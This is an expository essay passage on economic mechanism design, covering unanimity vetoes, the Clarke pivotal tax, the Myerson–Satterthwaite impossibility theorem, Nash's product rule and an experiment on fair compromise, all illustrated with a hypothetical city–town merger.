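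A defender of the veto can reply that blocking a decision is different from ruling. The town can stop the city from annexing it, but it can't tax the city or run the city's schools. This reply is good when the existing arrangement is fair, but much weaker when the arrangement came about through theft or conquest, because a veto then helps the people who profited from it.

Wicksell saw this problem and wanted very high inheritance taxes to make people's starting positions more equal. But rich heirs would presumably veto those taxes. Anyone who defends a veto on Wicksell's terms therefore has to accept that someone must impose a fair starting point without everyone's agreement before the requirement of consent can apply.

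We also have to decide what counts as doing nothing. On Rae's reading, Wicksell required unanimity to continue spending as well as to increase it. One taxpayer could then close a school that had been open for forty years. If the rule instead required unanimity for any change to the budget, one parent could keep the school open indefinitely. Likewise, if the city had absorbed the town fifty years ago, a unanimity rule for changing boundaries would let a single city resident stop the town from leaving.

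### A tax that makes people honest

Someone who follows the sum rule doesn't need anyone's agreement, but does need to know how much each person would gain or lose. People will exaggerate these amounts if there is no penalty for doing so. A resident who would lose $10,000 from the merger has an incentive to claim that she would lose $100,000.

In 1971, the economist Edward Clarke published a solution now called the pivotal or Clarke tax. *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) explains it with three voters and two options. Each voter says how much money their preferred option is worth to them, and the option with the larger total wins. Anyone whose statement changed the result then pays a tax equal to the net loss this caused the others.

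To make the example concrete, suppose Bob proposes a road across a meadow, which Ann and Carol would rather leave as it is.

| Person | Value of keeping the meadow | Value of the road | Result without this person | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $30 | – | Road wins, $60 to $40 | $20 |
| Bob | – | $60 | Meadow wins, $70 to $0 | $0 |
| Carol | $40 | – | Road wins, $60 to $30 | $30 |

The meadow wins by $70 to $60. Nobody can do better by lying. If Ann claimed only $15 to avoid the tax, the road would win, and she would lose something worth $30 to save $20. If Bob claimed $100, he would get his road but pay $70 for something worth $60 to him.

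But Ann and Carol have paid $50 between them to keep a meadow they already had. Both would be better off if Bob had never proposed the road. The organisers can't give the money back, because people would then have a reason to misstate their values to get a larger refund. Fryxell argues in *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem* that nobody should have to pay if nothing is produced, and proposes a cost-sharing version of the tax that meets this condition.

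Losers can be even worse off. If the road were worth $80 to Bob, it would go ahead and he would pay $70, the amount Ann and Carol lose. None of this could go to them as compensation, because that would give them a reason to overstate their losses. Tideman and Tullock acknowledge that the process could let people tear down a man's house to make a park, if they valued the park more than he valued the house. They suggest a constitutional rule requiring reasonable compensation in such cases. That seems sensible, but if the payment can't depend on what the owner says the house is worth to him, someone who is unusually attached to his home will still lose.

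The city would pay up to $18 million for the merger and the town would need $10 million to accept it, so the merger is chosen. No single person's statement changes the result, so nobody pays any tax, and the town gets no compensation.

The tax is also vulnerable to groups that coordinate, as Tideman and Tullock admit. If two town residents each exaggerated their loss by $10 million, the town's total would rise to $30 million and the town would stay independent. If either resident's statement were removed, the total would still be almost $20 million, enough to win, so neither would pay anything.

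### One buyer and one seller

We might hope to find a better scheme that reveals what people want and also lets them refuse. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this is impossible even for two people trading one object. They assume that the buyer and seller each know what the object is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. No trading scheme can then satisfy all of these conditions:

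- They trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
- Each does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Each can stay out, so nobody has to take part if they expect to lose.
- No outsider contributes money.

The result covers every possible way of bargaining, including ones in which people bluff. For any such process, we could ask both people for their true values and then bluff on their behalf, so a scheme in which both answer honestly could produce the same outcome.

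We can compare the best imaginable result with the best voluntary one in the standard example, where the buyer's value b and the seller's value s are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

1. If they always traded when b was larger than s, they would gain the gap between the two values, which we can call g. A gap of size g has a probability density of 1 − g, because large gaps are rarer than small ones. The average gain, counting cases without a trade as zero, is therefore the integral of g(1 − g) from 0 to 1, which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.
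2. One way to make both people honest is to have the buyer pay the seller's stated value and give the seller the buyer's stated value. Lying can't improve either person's price. But the seller receives b and the buyer pays only s, so an outsider has to cover the gap, which costs 1/6 on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no fully efficient voluntary scheme can manage with a smaller subsidy.
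3. Without a subsidy, the best scheme lets them trade only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. The average gain is the integral of g(1 − g) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64.

The best voluntary scheme achieves a gain of 9/64, compared with a possible 1/6, so the right to refuse loses about 16% of the possible gain. The scheme misses 7/16 of the worthwhile trades, or about 44%, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

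A simple bargaining game achieves this result. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at s asks for ⅔s + ¼, and a buyer who values it at b offers ⅔b + 1/12. Suppose s is 0.3 and b is 0.5. The seller asks for 0.45, the buyer offers about 0.42, and they don't trade, although a price of 0.4 would have made both better off. The trade fails because each tries to get a better price without knowing the worst price the other would accept.

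Full efficiency becomes possible if people have no right to refuse. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found schemes that always produce the efficient result without a subsidy. Under these schemes, however, someone who already knows their own value may expect to do worse than if there were no trade.

The theorem doesn't apply when both sides know there is something to gain. If everyone knew that the merger was worth at least $15 million to the city and would cost the town at most $12 million, a payment of $13 million would always be acceptable to both. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, stresses that the impossibility arises when gains from trade are uncertain. Trade also becomes almost fully efficient as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, according to several results cited in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*. But this is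 little help to the city, because no other town could sell it the same land.

If the town negotiates as a single body, letting it refuse might mean losing a modest part of the possible gain. The 16% loss in one simple model suggests that a veto for the town needn't prevent most of the mergers with large benefits, though we can't use this figure to predict what would happen in a real merger.

### A thousand separate vetoes

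The prospects are much worse if every resident can refuse. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, when each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose. They prove that, under very mild conditions and with independent values, the probability that an efficient project goes ahead falls to zero as the number of people grows. The same happens even in an example where everyone knows that going ahead is efficient.

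Suppose each of the town's 1,000 residents is equally likely to lose $1,000 or $19,000 from the merger, and only she knows which. The town's total loss will be close to $10 million, well below the $18 million that the city is willing to pay. But a resident who would lose $1,000 can claim that she would lose $19,000. Her claim alone hardly affects whether the merger goes ahead, so she risks almost nothing by exaggerating. The city can't tell who is exaggerating, so it would have to offer everyone about $19,000, or $19 million in total. That is more than it is willing to pay, so the merger fails and the two places miss out on a gain of about $8 million.

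Each resident asks for an amount that some of them really would lose, and the total is still too high, so the problem doesn't depend on one greedy neighbour. The city would also struggle to raise the money if its own residents could refuse to contribute, since each would have a reason to understate what the merger was worth to them.

One solution is to exclude people who don't pay. A group can run a swimming pool this way, because someone who claims not to care about swimming doesn't get in. Exclusion is harder with a boundary, since the merger changes it for everyone or for no one.

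Another way is to let the town decide by majority vote. Suppose 600 residents would lose $1,000 each and the other 400 would lose $19,000 each. If the city offered everyone $2,000, the 600 could outvote the 400 and accept. Majority voting makes a deal possible, but this one would leave each of the 400 worse off by $17,000. The town's right to refuse would not protect the residents with the most to lose.

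Someone who thinks any one person's refusal should be decisive can consistently accept all of this and say that we have no right to the lost gains. But this position would rule out most public works in any large community, including many that almost everyone wants.

### Multiplying gains instead of adding utilities

John Nash's rule of multiplying utilities, which he proposed in 1950, starts from what would happen if people failed to agree. We consider only options that leave nobody worse off than that, and choose the one with the largest value of

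(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ),

where uᵢ(x) is person i's utility under option x and dᵢ is that person's utility without an agreement. The product is zero if anyone gains nothing, so it favours options that give everyone a reason to agree. It also avoids the problem of scale that troubles the sum. Doubling all of one person's utilities doubles the product for every option, so the ranking stays the same.

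Without a merger agreement, everyone has 50 units. The uncompensated merger leaves the town's residents at 40, so the criterion excludes it. Staying separate gives everyone a gain of zero, so the product of the gains is zero. The compensated merger gives everyone a gain of 0.8, so the product is positive. This equal split of the 8,000-unit surplus also yields the largest product, because the product of factors with a fixed total is largest when they are equal. The criterion therefore selects the version that leaves everyone at 50.8.

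This is an attractive result, but it depends on who is bargaining and on what happens if they fail to agree.

| Who bargains, and from what starting point | Each city resident | Each town resident |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 individuals, all starting at 50 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Two councils with equal weight, everyone starting at 50 | 50.4 | 54 |
| 10,000 individuals, with the town starting at 45 | 51.3 | 46.3 |

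In the second row, the two councils split the surplus equally, and the town's 4,000 units give each resident a much larger gain because it has fewer residents. In the third row, the city has threatened to cut off the town's water if it refuses, which would lower each town resident's utility to 45. The criterion now selects a merger that leaves the town worse off than it was before the threat. To avoid this, we have to say that the city has no right to make the threat, which we can't derive from the formula.

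The product, like the sum, is the same whether the merger is voted for or imposed. It gives people the protection that a right to refuse normally provides, but not the right itself.

### What people consider a fair compromise

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people prefer the sum or the product of utilities. It asked adults in the United States to imagine a local health department choosing between three proposals that would affect three equally large groups. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper medical visits, and participants picked the "best compromise".

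In one case, the proposals would reduce the average cost of a visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum selects the second proposal and the product selects the third. When the two rules disagreed like this, participants who saw only the numbers chose the product's option 116 times out of 216 and the sum's option 37 times. Other participants also saw bar charts, in which the sum's option covered the largest area. If the charts had any effect, they should have made that option more attractive, but these participants chose it only 26 times and the product's option 165 times.

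People seem to care about both the total and how evenly it is shared, and the product is one way of combining the two. To test whether a liking for equality alone could explain the preference for the product, Moore and colleagues compared it with a version of the sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality, and with a rule that favours the worst-off group. Participants still preferred the product when it disagreed with either of them. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, people preferred maximising the total to helping the worst off as much as possible.

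The word "compromise" may have encouraged participants to look for something that every group could accept, and they might have answered differently if asked which proposal would do the most good. Some also seem to have found the task difficult. When both rules favoured the same proposal, participants without charts chose it only 56 times out of 132. More importantly for the merger, every proposal gave every group at least a small benefit, so no group had anything to lose by accepting. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence about how people want to share gains, but not about whether they think a group that would lose should be able to refuse.
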